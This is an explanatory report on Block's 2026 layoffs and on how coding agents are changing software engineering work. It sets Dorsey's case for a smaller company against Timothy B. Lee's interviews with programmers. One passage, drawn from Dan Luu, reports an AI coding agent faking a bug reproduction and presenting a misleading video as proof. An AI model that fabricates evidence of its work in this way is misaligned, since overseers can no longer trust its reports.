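# Block's 2026 layoffs and the effect of AI on software engineering work

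## Block, its February 2026 job cuts and coding agents

Block, Inc. is an American financial technology company that sells payment, banking and lending services to small businesses and consumers. On 26 February 2026, its co-founder and chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs, and gave AI tools as the reason. Other large employers had cut more people in the preceding months. *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026) quotes a commentary in which the market analyst Stephen Innes told clients that Block stood out because it did not play down the link to AI. The announcement became a test case in an argument about how much work coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and test software, leave for programmers.

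### The company and its headcount

Block began in 2009 with Square, which lets shops and restaurants take card payments and now also sells them software for orders, inventory and payroll. More than 4.5 million sellers took $250 billion in payments through it in 2025, according to Block's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator. Cash App, the consumer business, started as a way to send money to friends and is now much like a bank, with a debit card, short-term loans and 59 million accounts active each month. Afterpay lets shoppers split a purchase, usually into three or four instalments two weeks apart. Block pays the retailer at once, less a fee, and bears the loss if the shopper never pays.

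Block measures its growth by gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what it sells. Revenue would be misleading, mainly because Block's bitcoin business brought in $1.98 billion of revenue but only $118 million of gross profit in the last quarter of 2025. The whole company's gross profit was $10.36 billion in 2025, up 17% from 2024.

Headcount had been falling for more than two years before the February announcement. Block had just over 13,000 employees at the end of September 2023, its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, said on the *Third Quarter 2023 Earnings Call* (2023). She announced a cap of 12,000, which Block would reach by the end of 2024 through performance management, merging duplicate teams and dropping lower priorities. The cap would stay until the business had clearly outgrown the organisation. "We know the inverse is true today," Block (2023) wrote in its letter to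 shareholders that quarter. Management was therefore saying that it had hired too many people well before coding agents were part of the explanation.

The first large cut came in January 2024. Engadget's *Block is reportedly laying off around 1000 workers* cited a source who put the number at nearly 1,000 people, most of them in Cash App, Square and operations. That July, Dorsey warned staff of a reorganisation that might feel "big and disruptive or uncomfortable", according to a memo Hays (2024) obtained for *Jack Dorsey is about to overhaul Block in a reorg*. In March 2025 Block cut another 931 jobs, about 8% of a workforce of 11,300, and closed 748 open positions. According to Payments Dive, Dorsey wrote in an email to staff that 460 people were cut for performance and 391 for "strategy", and that 80 manager posts were removed to flatten the hierarchy. He also wrote that the company was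 not trying to replace people with AI.

By 31 December 2025 Block had 10,205 full-time employees, more than a fifth fewer than at its 2023 peak. Its quarterly gross profit rose from $1.90 billion in the third quarter of 2023 to $2.87 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. Block was therefore growing with fewer people before the February 2026 cuts, and coding agents probably did not make that possible in 2024, when they were still weak.

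Early in February 2026, Block managers began telling hundreds of employees during annual performance reviews that they might lose their jobs. Unnamed insiders cited in *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) said up to 10% of the workforce was at risk. Less than three weeks later, the figure was 40%. Either the larger plan already existed when the reviews began or management decided on it very quickly, and Block has published nothing that shows which.

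### The cut of 26 February 2026

Dorsey announced the cuts in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* and in a note to staff that he also posted online as @jack. Block would go from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000, a cut of over 4,000. Press reports called this 40% or "nearly half"; it was a little over 41% of the year-end headcount. The 4,000 includes people "entering into consultation", a process in which employers in some countries must discuss planned redundancies with staff before carrying them out. It is not a count of programmers, though people often cite it as one, and Dorsey's note doesn't break it down by occupation.

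Employees who lost their jobs in the United States received:

- 20 weeks' salary, plus one week for each year at the company
- the shares due to them up to the end of May
- six months of health care
- their work devices and $5,000 in cash

Someone with five years' service left with 25 weeks' pay. Staff elsewhere were to get similar support, adjusted to local rules. Everyone at the company learned the same day whether they were staying. Dorsey wrote that he preferred one hard cut to repeated rounds, which damage morale and trust. He also accepted that some choices about whom to let go might prove wrong, and said the plan had room to correct them.

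Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that a listed company must file on major events, put the cost at $450 million to $500 million, mostly cash for notice periods, severance and benefits. That is somewhat more than $100,000 for each person leaving. Block expected to book most of the charge in the first quarter and finish the cuts by the end of June. The filing describes the purpose of the cuts as aligning the company's structure with its "operating model and strategic priorities", without mentioning AI. Dorsey gives the AI rationale in a letter attached to the same filing, where he says that a much smaller team with the right tools can do more.

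Along with the cut, Block raised its 2026 forecast and now expected gross profit of $12.20 billion, up 18%, and adjusted operating income (operating profit after certain exclusions) of $3.20 billion, up 54%. Gross profit per employee was about $1 million in 2025, using the year-end workforce, and would be about $2 million with 6,000 people. But the forecast still implied higher running costs overall. The gap between gross profit and adjusted operating income, which is roughly equal to those costs, was about $8.3 billion in 2025 and would be $9.0 billion in 2026, so other costs would evidently grow by more than the savings on staff.

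Block's shares rose on the news, but reports of the gain range from 17% to more than 20% because they were written at different times. Block published the news after the market closed on Thursday, with its shares at $54.53. They rose about 26%, to nearly $69, in after-hours trading, where few shares change hands and prices swing widely. SiliconANGLE's *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (2026), written that evening, reported a gain of more than 23%. The shares lost some of this gain in Friday's regular session. They were up nearly 18% when Angelo (2026) reported on them in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*, and Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) recorded a close of $63.70, up $9.17 or 16.82%. BNN Bloomberg's *World shares are mostly higher in a week dominated by AI news* (2026) rounded this to 16.8%. The closing gain is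 the best figure to cite. On roughly 599 million shares, it added about $5.5 billion to the company's value, on a day when the broader US market fell.

It is harder to say how much of the rise in the share price was a response to the job cuts. The quarter's results came out at the same time, but they were close to analysts' expectations, with earnings per share one cent above and revenue slightly below. The remaining explanations are the cuts and the higher profit forecast, which depended partly on the cuts. Investors were betting on future profit, so the price would also have risen if Block had simply employed 4,000 people it did not need.

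### What a coding agent does

Programmers have used language models in three main ways, which differ in how much labour they can save. The first was autocomplete, in which the model suggests the next line or few lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. With a chatbot, the programmer describes a problem, perhaps pastes in some code, and gets an answer. The answer may be long and good, but the programmer still has to copy it into the right file, run it and, if it fails, return to the chatbot with the error message.

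A coding agent takes over that last part. It is a program that uses a language model to read code, edit it, run commands and tests, and repeat until a task is done. The model can only take in and produce text, so it relies on surrounding software, called the agent harness, to open files and run commands. The harness sends the model the programmer's instruction and a list of tools, such as "search the files", "change these lines" or "run this command". When the model outputs a tool request, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer, or when a limit or a person stops it. Block's own harness, goose, is open source. Fortune's *She joined Block to build AI* (2026) is about a member of the goose team who lost her job in the February cut. Block also has an internal system, Builderbot, that coordinates several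 agents across its code.

In a hypothetical example of the loop, three people split a $10.00 restaurant bill and the restaurant later refunds it, but only $9.99 goes back. A programmer tells the agent to find out why refunds on split bills are a cent short, fix the bug, and add a test.

The agent starts with the repository, which holds the program's code and the history of its changes. A large repository contains far more text than a model can take in at once, so the agent searches for "refund", opens a handful of files and finds the cause. The refund code divides 1,000 cents by three, rounds down to 333 and pays that amount to each card, for a total of 999.

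The agent then writes a test, a short piece of code that checks whether the refunds add up to the original bill, and changes the refund code so that the last card gets the leftover cent. When it runs the tests, the new one passes, but an old one fails. An earlier programmer had written that test to check that no card gets back more than it paid. The restaurant had charged the first card $3.34 and the other two $3.33, so the agent's fix sends the extra cent to the wrong card.

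The harness feeds the failure message back to the model. The agent then opens the code that made the original charges and rewrites the refund to return the amount charged to each card, and both tests pass. With autocomplete or a chatbot, the programmer would have had to respond to the failure. Programming suits agents because so much of it comes with checks like these tests, which a machine can run in seconds and which help show what went wrong.

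The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the repository with the altered lines marked and a description of what they do. The live product has not changed yet. The pull request starts continuous integration (CI), an automatic process that builds the whole program with the proposed change and runs the full set of tests, often thousands of them, on a clean machine. CI catches fixes that break other parts of the program. If it fails, the agent can read the log and try again.

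But CI catches only the problems that someone has written a test for. Code review, the check of a pull request by a person or program other than its author, is meant to catch the others. Here, a colleague reads the change and asks what happens if the restaurant has already partly refunded one of the three cards. The new code would return the full $3.34 on top of the earlier refund, and no test covered that case. The agent changes the code to subtract the earlier refund and adds a test for it, CI runs again, and the reviewer approves. Someone merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the code, and the fix goes out to customers with the next release.

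The agent did the searching, typing and testing. People wrote the instruction and spotted the partial refund, and someone would still have to decide whether to find and pay all the customers who had been a cent short.

### What the parties disagree about

The first dispute about Block is whether AI caused the cut at all. Tech Brew's *The headcount hard reset* (2026) gave two readings of the cut, as a serious warning sign or as "AI-washing", which means giving AI as the reason for job cuts made mainly for other reasons. Block's record since 2023 lends some support to the second reading, as does Dorsey's acknowledgment, reported by Angelo, that the cut was partly a reaction to overhiring during the pandemic. Overhiring and AI could both have contributed, since a company with too many people may put off a painful cut for years and make it when new tools lower the risk.

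If AI did contribute to the cuts, how much it contributed depends on how much faster agents make the work. An agent might do the refund fix above in minutes instead of an afternoon, but writing the instruction and reviewing the change take as long as before, and a badly written change takes longer to review. The gains were still hard to find across the economy when Block made the cuts. Angelo cites a survey of 6,000 executives in four countries that found no major effect of AI on their firms' operations. Such surveys lag, though, and the economist Anton Korinek told Angelo that AI's abilities had advanced rapidly in the previous few months.

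Observers also disagree about which parts of the job will stay with people. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, writing the day after the announcement, argued that agents are changing programming without making programmers obsolete. The answer depends a lot on whether the question about the partial refund has to come from someone who knows the business, or whether a second agent could have asked it.

Even a large, lasting gain in speed would not determine what happens to jobs. If each new feature takes half the labour, a company can build the same software with half the programmers or twice the software with all of them. The choice depends on how much more software its customers will pay for. Block chose to shrink, and Korinek thought competition might push other companies to follow once a few had started. Dorsey predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year, by the end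 of February 2027.

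## Block's case: a smaller company with AI agents can do more

Dorsey argues that AI agents not only save programmers time but have changed what it takes to build and run a company, and that Block would therefore work better with 6,000 people than with 10,000. He made the argument briefly on the day of the cuts, and over the next two months he and two of his executives, Amrita Ahuja and Owen Jennings, explained it in more detail in interviews. All three were defending a decision they had already made, and nearly all their figures come from inside Block.

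### Dorsey's thesis

In Block's shareholder letter, Dorsey wrote that a significantly smaller team using the company's own tools could "do more and do it better", and that the tools were improving faster every week. Axios' *Mass layoffs* (2026) quotes his post on X, which described the tools as "paired with smaller and flatter teams".

It is easy to see how fewer people could do more if machines take over some of the work, but less obvious how they could do it better. The best argument is that smaller teams need less coordination. A team of 14 has 91 pairs of people who may need to consult each other, while a team of three has only three. If agents can replace the lost labour, the smaller team can produce as much with far fewer meetings.

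Dorsey also promised "extreme focus". Block would build financial capabilities such as payments and loans, the apps and devices that deliver them, software that offers customers advice before they ask, and an AI model to run the company's own operations. Eventually customers would build their own features on top of these. But a company that builds fewer things needs fewer people even without AI, and Dorsey never distinguished the jobs cut because of this focus from those cut because of AI.

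### The change in December 2025

Jennings, who runs product, operations and customer support at Block, gave the fullest account in *What Happens When a Public Company Goes All In on AI* (2026), an episode of The a16z Show, a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said Block launched goose, its agent harness, in early 2024 and made steady progress with it for two years. Then, in late November and the first week of December 2025, he saw a "binary change". He said models had until then been good mainly at writing new programs, but within a couple of weeks they had become "incredibly capable working with existing complex code bases".

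This matters a great deal for a company like Block. A new program has no existing customers or tests to disrupt, but much of the work at a payments company founded in 2009 is changing code that already handles other people's money. The split-bill refund was a small example, since the agent had to find out how an earlier programmer had divided the charge.

Jennings said that a software company's output had risen with its headcount for decades, but that this link "basically broke" in the first week of December. According to Jennings, one or two engineers, or an engineer and a designer, could now be "10, 20, 100x more productive".

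His dates don't fit the models he credited, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 weren't publicly available until 5 February 2026. In the first week of December, the newest coding models were Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released on 19 November. OpenAI added GPT-5.2 on 11 December. *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026) gives Dorsey's version of events, which names the same two models he credited. In his account, Block's leaders tried the tools over the holidays, found them much stronger than before, and agreed on their return that the company would have to change in size.

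This is probably a slip. By April people at Block had been using the February models for two months, and Jennings's "late November" is within days of Opus 4.5's release. But the February models may also have played a part. Dorsey said Block went from exploring the idea to carrying it out within three weeks. If he was counting back from the announcement on 26 February, the three weeks began on 5 February, the day the two models came out. Block would then have started discussing the idea because of the December models and decided to go ahead because of the February ones, which would also explain why managers were still preparing for a cut of up to 10% in early February.

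In Estrada's *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (2026), Ahuja describes a much longer process, calling the cut part of a "two-year journey" and denying that it was an overnight decision. The accounts are compatible if she meant the years spent building and adopting tools, and Dorsey meant the weeks spent deciding how many people to keep.

### Squads in place of feature teams

According to Jennings, a typical feature team before the cut had eight engineers working on servers, four working on the apps that customers use, a product manager and a designer. These 14 people worked through a list of planned features in order and stayed with one product, such as banking, more or less permanently. Block replaced such teams with squads of one to six people, which spend a few work cycles on one product and then move to another.

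Jennings's main example was a squad of three building what a team of 14 would have built. He also described Moneybot, a Cash App chatbot that answers customers' questions about their money and can act for them. For that project, he compared a team of 15 with a team of four plus $2,000 of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. He didn't say what period the $2,000 covered.

Both examples imply that each remaining person does the work of four or five, if the squad delivers as much in the same time. That would be a very large gain, but well short of tenfold. The multiples of 10 to 100 probably describe what a few people achieved on tasks that suit agents. If a company believed its average engineer had gained that much, it would have kept far fewer engineers than even these squads require.

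Jennings also thought that the cut itself would make people more productive. Four people doing a job meant for 15 can't wait for one change to be reviewed and fixed before starting the next. They have to run many agents at once and check each one's work. He called the cut a "massive forcing function" for this way of working. He may well be right, since people often keep old habits until something makes them stop. But Ahuja acknowledged to Estrada that the remaining staff would carry more work for a while, so a rise in output per person after February could come from better tools, longer days or both.

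### Duplicate structures and the chain of command

Dorsey gave reasons for a smaller Block that have little to do with coding agents. Replying to critics on X, he said Block overhired during the pandemic partly because it had built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, each with its own chief executive, engineers and designers. Block merged them in 2024, so engineering, design and product now each have a single head.

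Dorsey regarded that problem as solved by 2024. He wrote that treating overhiring as the whole explanation "misses all the complexity", because Block had since expanded in lending, banking and instalment payments. The merger is still relevant to the February cut. Squads can move between Square and Cash App only because the two no longer have separate staffs, and a company that merges two engineering departments may take a year or more to find out how many people it no longer needs.

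Dorsey's other reason was the hierarchy itself. He explained it in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay he wrote with Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia who sits on Block's board. Munis (2026) dates the essay to 31 March, a month after the cut. It starts from the old observation that one leader can manage only about three to eight people. An organisation of thousands therefore needs layers of managers to pass information up and decisions down, and every added layer slows both. Dorsey and Botha argue that companies have accepted this because nothing else could carry the information.

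They think AI now can. Block's employees mostly work remotely, so their decisions, plans, code and problems are already written down. A system that reads all these records could keep a current picture of what each team is doing and where it is stuck, which Dorsey and Botha call a "company world model". An engineer who needs to know what another team has decided would ask the system instead of a manager.

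Their scheme would have no permanent middle managers, only three kinds of job. Specialists build and run the systems. A "directly responsible individual" is in charge of a problem, such as why one group of merchants keeps leaving Square, and can draw on any team for perhaps 90 days to solve it. "Player-coaches" still write code or design products, and help the people around them improve.

Block had moved some way towards this by April. Jennings estimated that the development side had lost 50% to 60% of its management layers, that his own product side had two layers, or three in places, and that meetings had fallen by 70% or 80%. A United Nations University article describes a large digital payments company, evidently Block, that abolished titles such as vice president and director and eventually aims to have no management layers.

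Block's flattening so far doesn't require AI to have replaced any managers. If a company of 6,000 has three layers of managers below its chief executive, each manager needs eight or nine direct reports, which is about the traditional limit. With two layers, each needs about 18. At some point between those two figures, the company starts to depend on the world model working. Dorsey and Botha admit that Block is at an early stage and that parts of the plan "will likely break before they work".

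The hierarchy argument became more prominent over time. In February, Dorsey wrote mainly about tools and speed. By December, Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) gave the slow chain of command as his explanation for the 4,000 job losses. But flattening the hierarchy was already one of his aims in the March 2025 cuts, which he did not attribute to AI.

### How management planned the cut

Ahuja told Estrada that nobody at the top had set a percentage to cut. Jennings contrasted this with the usual method, in which a finance chief works out that the company must cut, for example, 16% of its staff to reach a profit target. Block's executives instead asked what the organisation should look like given the new tools, and built it from scratch.

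Dorsey said management looked for the "minimal number of people" in three steps. It first estimated how many people the company needed to keep the service running without interruption, then how many it needed to satisfy regulators, and finally how many it needed to grow, keep its promises to investors and rebuild itself around AI. Ahuja and Jennings listed much the same priorities. Jennings said an outage would be the worst thing that could happen after a cut of this size, and that there had been none in the first weeks.

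The cuts varied a lot by department. Jennings said Block "basically did not touch" its compliance staff or the engineers who build compliance software, even where tools could have done some of the work. Block also had about as many regulatory lawyers and salespeople seeking new customers as in January. Software development took the deepest cuts and looked completely different. Management was evidently willing to rely on agents only where tests and reviewers can catch a mistake before it reaches customers, and not where a regulator might be the first to find it.

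Money may still have played a part, even without a percentage target. Dorsey's third step included promises to investors, and Block had recently given investors long-term profit goals. On the earnings call, Ahuja attributed the higher profit forecast partly to the smaller cost base. If the executives' account is accurate, though, they didn't pick 40% first and find the reasons later.

Dorsey said they had kept some extra people in case they had made mistakes in their calculations, and that they had made some. Executives judged in a matter of weeks which of 10,000 people's work the company could do without, so errors were close to certain. Ahuja left room to correct them by hiring. Block had capped its workforce in 2023 but set no hard limit this time, and she expected to hire more salespeople and AI engineers.

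### What management had seen and what it expected

On Block's earnings call, Ahuja was more careful than Dorsey. She told investors that some of Block's automation was at an early stage and that its long-term effect would "depend on thoughtful implementation at scale". She also said that small teams with coding agents had finished engineering work in a fraction of the time, when it would once have taken weeks. She later gave Estrada the example of a model for judging lending risk, which used to take a full quarter to build.

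Dorsey and Jennings often went from describing present results to predicting future ones within a few sentences.

| Area | What management reported by early April 2026 | What it expected later |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | Agents wrote most of a typical feature and people finished it; features took a week or two instead of a couple of months | Agents study customers, build features and improve them hundreds or thousands of times a day, perhaps with people only as editors |
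| Customer support and operations | Chatbots and AI phone systems handled most customer inquiries | Agents make better risk and compliance decisions than large teams of people |
| Management | Fewer layers and far fewer meetings | A model of the company does the coordinating and middle management disappears |
| Products | Moneybot drew charts of a customer's spending on request | Software generates a different app for each customer |

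The reported gains are substantial, but they don't account for the size of the cut. The one broad measure Ahuja gave was a rise of more than 40% since September in the code shipped per engineer. At exactly 40%, 71 engineers could ship what 100 had shipped before, which would justify cutting 29% of them. Block cut 41% of its staff overall and a larger share in development. A tenfold gain for engineers in general, starting in December, would also have raised the average code shipped per engineer much further by late February.

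The remainder must have come from somewhere else, such as dropped projects, surplus staff or confidence in what the tools would soon do. Jennings acknowledged the last of these, saying that management designed the new organisation around the tools it had and "what we expect to happen in the coming months and quarters". That was reasonable after three months in which the models had improved so quickly, but it also made the cut partly a bet, and Block's results in February could not show whether the bet was sound.

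### The argument for one large cut

In his February note, Dorsey rejected the more cautious approach of cutting the jobs that agents could already replace and then cutting again as the tools improved. He wanted to protect morale and trust. Ahuja said that the leaders had considered a series of smaller cuts and decided that each would mean reorganising the company again. Jennings imagined a company that lays off 15% of its staff, announces that all is well, and then lays off another 15%. It would need three such rounds to shrink by nearly 40%, and after the first, everybody would be waiting for the next. He thought that most companies without a founder in charge would cut in stages like this because their leaders lack the authority to make one large cut.

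Dorsey also argued that acting early was fairer. If he knew that Block would end up much smaller, he preferred to make the cuts while it was growing and could afford to treat people well, rather than with "backs against a wall". The February severance terms give this argument some support.

Small cuts let a company learn as it goes, a large advantage that none of the three executives discussed. If cutting the first 15% leads to outages or late products, the company can stop there. A company that cuts 40% at once discovers its mistakes after the people who could have fixed them have left.

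The case for a single cut also conflicts with the rest of Dorsey's thesis. If the tools get better every week, the number of people Block needs keeps falling, and a cut that was the right size in February is too small by autumn. Management could avoid a second round only by cutting extra jobs in advance, in anticipation of better tools, or by growing fast enough to need everyone it kept.

The second round of layoffs came on 4 November 2026. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, says Block cut jobs in customer operations, risk operations and a group that produces training and other content. Block did not disclose how many. The message to staff mentioned better tools for routine tasks but did not name AI. US employees were to get at least seven weeks' severance plus a week for each year of service, compared with a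 starting point of 20 weeks in the February package.

In April, Jennings predicted that agents would take over customer support and risk operations, among other areas, so the November cuts fit the claim that better tools let Block run with fewer people. But they are strong evidence against the claim that one deep cut would spare the remaining employees another. Including those in January 2024 and March 2025, Block has made four rounds of layoffs in under three years.

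### Whether other companies can follow

In February, Dorsey forecast that most companies would follow within a year and said they were already late. In August, he said other businesses could copy Block's approach (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). In October, Ahuja described a "new frontier" in what organisations look like and said agents had begun to appear on company organisation charts (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*).

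His colleagues were less sure about the timing. Ahuja expected each company's pace to depend on how much it had experimented. Jennings declined to predict. He said Block could reorganise as it did because it had spent more than two years building goose and internal tools on top of it, and that other companies would have to do similar work.

Dorsey and Botha say their plan requires a company whose work already exists as written records. The company must also understand something about its customers that competitors can't easily learn. Block has the payment records of millions of buyers and sellers. They write that a company with nothing comparable will cut staff, have better margins for a few quarters and eventually "get absorbed by something smarter".

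Block's reasoning implies that most companies could copy its layoffs within a year, but that few could also copy its changes to how people work. If executives attribute a wave of job cuts to AI before the end of February 2027, those cuts would therefore be weak support for Dorsey's forecast unless the companies had also changed how they work. Jennings thought it very clear that any given product would need fewer engineers, but allowed that there might be many more products for engineers to build.

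## Timothy B. Lee's case: programming is changing and programmers are still needed

Dorsey claimed that Block could manage with far fewer people, not that it could do without programmers. Two essays that went viral earlier in February 2026 made much stronger claims. Timothy B. Lee, who covers AI in his newsletter Understanding AI, argued against both when he wrote about the Block cuts a day after they happened. His view lies between theirs and that of the sceptics who thought coding agents were mostly hype.

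### Shumer's claim that programmers have lost the technical work

On 10 February, Matt Shumer, chief executive of OthersideAI, a startup that makes an AI writing tool, posted an essay called "Something Big Is Happening" on X. Two days later, QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026) reported that it had 73 million views, based on X's rather unreliable count. SFist (2026) reported that Shumer tied his alarm to the release of GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 on 5 February. Dorsey and Jennings credited the same two models for Block's change of mind.

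In the shortened version of *Something big is happening in AI* that Fortune published, Shumer (2026) wrote, "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job." A couple of months earlier, he had still been guiding the model and editing its work. Now he described the app he wanted, left his computer for four hours and came back to a finished product that he said was better than he would have made himself. The agent wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through the buttons, and fixed what looked or worked badly.

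Shumer insisted that he was reporting what had already happened to people in technology, and that everyone else who works at a screen would be next. He relayed estimates of one to five years from people who build the models. AI, he wrote, is "a general substitute for cognitive work". Some factory workers replaced by machines could retrain for office jobs, and shop staff could move into warehouses when the internet hurt shops, but he argued that people displaced by AI would be retraining for jobs that AI was also learning to do. Vredenburgh and Wong, who interviewed coders for a reply published by the London School of Economics, summarise his view as being that software engineers are "the first domino" to fall.

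Shumer conceded that some work would last longer, such as jobs that depend on years of trust or require someone to take legal responsibility. He thought these protections would only be temporary.

Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed with Shumer that AI can finish long, complex tasks at record speed, but called the rest of his essay irresponsible. Shumer's example also shows less than he claimed. He still chose the app, described what it should do and tested the result, which was "usually" perfect. The app was also new, whereas many programmers spend their time changing old code.

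### Citrini's waves of layoffs

On 22 February the investment research firm Citrini Research (2026) published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", based on an idea from the investor Alap Shah. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. The firm labelled it "a scenario, not a prediction", but investors took it seriously, and it probably contributed to a fall in share prices that week, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026).

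In the scenario, coding agents improve sharply in late 2025, and a competent developer can then copy the core of a typical business software product within weeks. Customers rarely need to do this, because the threat is enough to win a discount when a contract comes up for renewal. The software companies lay off staff to protect their profits and spend part of the savings on AI. Their customers do the same, and since much business software is priced per user, the software companies lose a fee for every job a customer cuts.

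Citrini Research gave an example of why a recession would not stop this. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million, so weak sales give it a reason to buy more AI. The people it laid off spend less, which hurts other companies.

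Citrini Research responded to the usual argument that new technology creates new jobs by saying that "displaced coders cannot simply move to 'AI management'", because AI can do that too. In its scenario, a few people remain to coordinate at the highest level or to judge matters of taste.

Most of the criticism concerned the economics. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported one such rebuttal, from a large trading firm, on the afternoon of 26 February, shortly before Block announced its cuts. Three days earlier, *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) had pointed out that cheaper goods leave people with more to spend elsewhere. Farming once provided 30% to 40% of jobs and now provides 2% to 5%, without mass unemployment. That is a good argument against a permanent slump, but it is little comfort to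 programmers, because most people who would once have been farmers now do other work.

### What Lee's interviews found

Lee thought it was hard to predict what future models would do, and he did not know how soon they would automate the work of lawyers or financial analysts. But he could ask programmers whether Shumer had described their working lives accurately. *Sorry skeptics, AI really is changing the programming profession* (Lee, 2026) drew on conversations with more than a dozen programmers and managers in the software industry.

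Lee concluded that Shumer was exaggerating. Agents did not consistently turn a single instruction into software that was ready for customers. People still had to make the big decisions about how the parts of a program fit together, write detailed instructions, and check the code. But he thought Shumer and Dorsey were right that something big was happening, because agents had made programmers much more productive.

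Jim Muller, one of Lee's sources, used to manage people at Google and now writes the software for two small companies he founded with his wife. He compared Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "a particularly reckless and nutty junior-level engineer", but believed it had increased his productivity dramatically. These opinions are compatible, because a junior engineer who works very fast and costs little is worth having if someone senior sets the tasks and catches the mistakes. Muller's years of managing people probably helped him do this.

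The programmer Dan Luu had a similar experience in 2025, and his *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes in more detail what reckless can mean. Luu asked OpenAI's agent, Codex, to find which past change had introduced a bug. Codex named several changes that could not be right, then a plausible one, and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video as proof. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it, but something seemed off, so he repeated the test by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial setup that faked the bug. The next change Codex named was the right one. Luu still thought the agent had saved him a great deal of time, and he went on to use agents more.

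Luu caught the fake because he was suspicious and knew how to run the real test. Someone who could not program would have been left with a convincing video that showed the wrong answer.

Lee also spoke to a manager of 20 programmers at a non-profit. The manager estimated that agents had helped the team more than double its productivity over the past year, measured by pull requests submitted each month. He also saw downsides to working this way.

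### A changed job and an obsolete one

Lee wrote in his subtitle that agents "aren't making programmers obsolete". A job becomes obsolete when employers no longer need anyone with those skills, whereas it only changes if the people who hold it spend their time on different tasks. Adam Tornhill, quoted in Fowler's *November Inflection* (2026), is a clear case of a changed job. After almost four decades of programming, he wrote his last line of code by hand in late 2025. He has since released plenty of software, all written by agents under his direction.

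Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* describes the same change across the profession. Software engineers now mainly check and maintain code that AI has written, and employers still need them because they have not yet found a way to do without them. The article cites research by Humlum and Vestergaard in Denmark, where workers have so far mostly moved to new tasks and kept their jobs. But the research covered employers that had introduced chatbots, which leave much more of the work to programmers than coding agents do.

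Programming could survive as a job but employ far fewer people. This possibility matters most for Block, and Lee's findings do not rule it out. Dorsey could accept all of them, since Block kept engineers to decide, instruct and check, and laid off many of the others.

Estimates of how much agents can raise a programmer's output may differ widely, depending on how much of the job is assumed to be writing code. Suppose agents reduce the time spent writing code to zero, while deciding, instructing and checking take as long as before. Output per person can at most double if those human tasks used to fill half of a programmer's time, but it can rise fivefold if they filled a fifth.

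On these assumptions, if the non-profit team doubled its output, the human tasks had filled at most half of its time. Jennings's example of three people replacing 14 implies a share of at most 3/14, or about 21%. Both teams still need programmers, but to produce only as much as before, the non-profit would need up to ten of its 20 people and Block three of its 14. Smaller teams also spend less time on meetings, so the real shares could be higher. Even so, employment depends much more on the size of the human part than on whether there is one.

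### How much a dozen interviews can show

Lee's evidence is enough to refute Shumer's description of the present. Shumer wrote that tech workers in general had watched AI go from a helpful tool to doing their jobs better than they did. Lee spoke to more than a dozen people in the industry, and he would have heard very different accounts if that had been the normal experience.

The interviews are much weaker evidence of how large the gains are. Lee did not choose his sources at random, and at least one, Muller, read his newsletter, so they may have been unusually interested in AI. People also judge their own speed poorly, so controlled studies, which compare similar tasks done with and without agents, are a better guide. Programmers who say that someone must check the code have an interest in that being true. They may be right, but some of the checking could be the kind of habit that Jennings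 hoped the cut would break.

A team can produce more pull requests without getting more done, even though counting them looks more objective than relying on impressions. The refund fix described earlier, for example, could have been one pull request or three. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes widely about coding agents, uses the pull request as his unit of work and adds changes to it until a feature is complete, so he decides how much goes into each one. Agents now open most of his pull requests, which makes it easy to split the same work into more of them.

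Mistakes can also raise the number of pull requests. If the reviewer had missed the partial refund case, the team would have needed another pull request to fix it and would have looked more productive. An agent that bundles a month's work into one pull request lowers the count. Lee specified the measure when he reported the manager's estimate, and "more than double" is best read as evidence of a large rise in activity.

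Counting code instead does not help. Charity Majors, an engineer quoted by Willison (2026), argues that in 2025 code went from something expensive that programmers looked after to something they could throw away and regenerate. When code is nearly free, more of it need not mean more value for customers, so Ahuja's figure of a 40% rise in code shipped per engineer at Block does not show that customers got more value.

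The date of the interviews also matters, because Lee's sources were still learning to use the new agents. Fowler treats November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out, as the turning point for coding agents, and notes that many busy people first tried the new models over the Christmas break. Lee's sources had therefore had good agents for about three months, and the models that alarmed Shumer for three weeks, so their gains may have been smaller than what was possible. But problems with code that nobody fully understands tend to appear later, when somebody has to change it.

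### Lee's view in June

In February, Lee described what programmers were doing at the time. He later returned to the subject by recommending *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, in which Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) forecast that AI will not replace software engineers. Lee called the essay "a much-needed corrective" to fears that coding agents would cause large-scale layoffs of software engineers.

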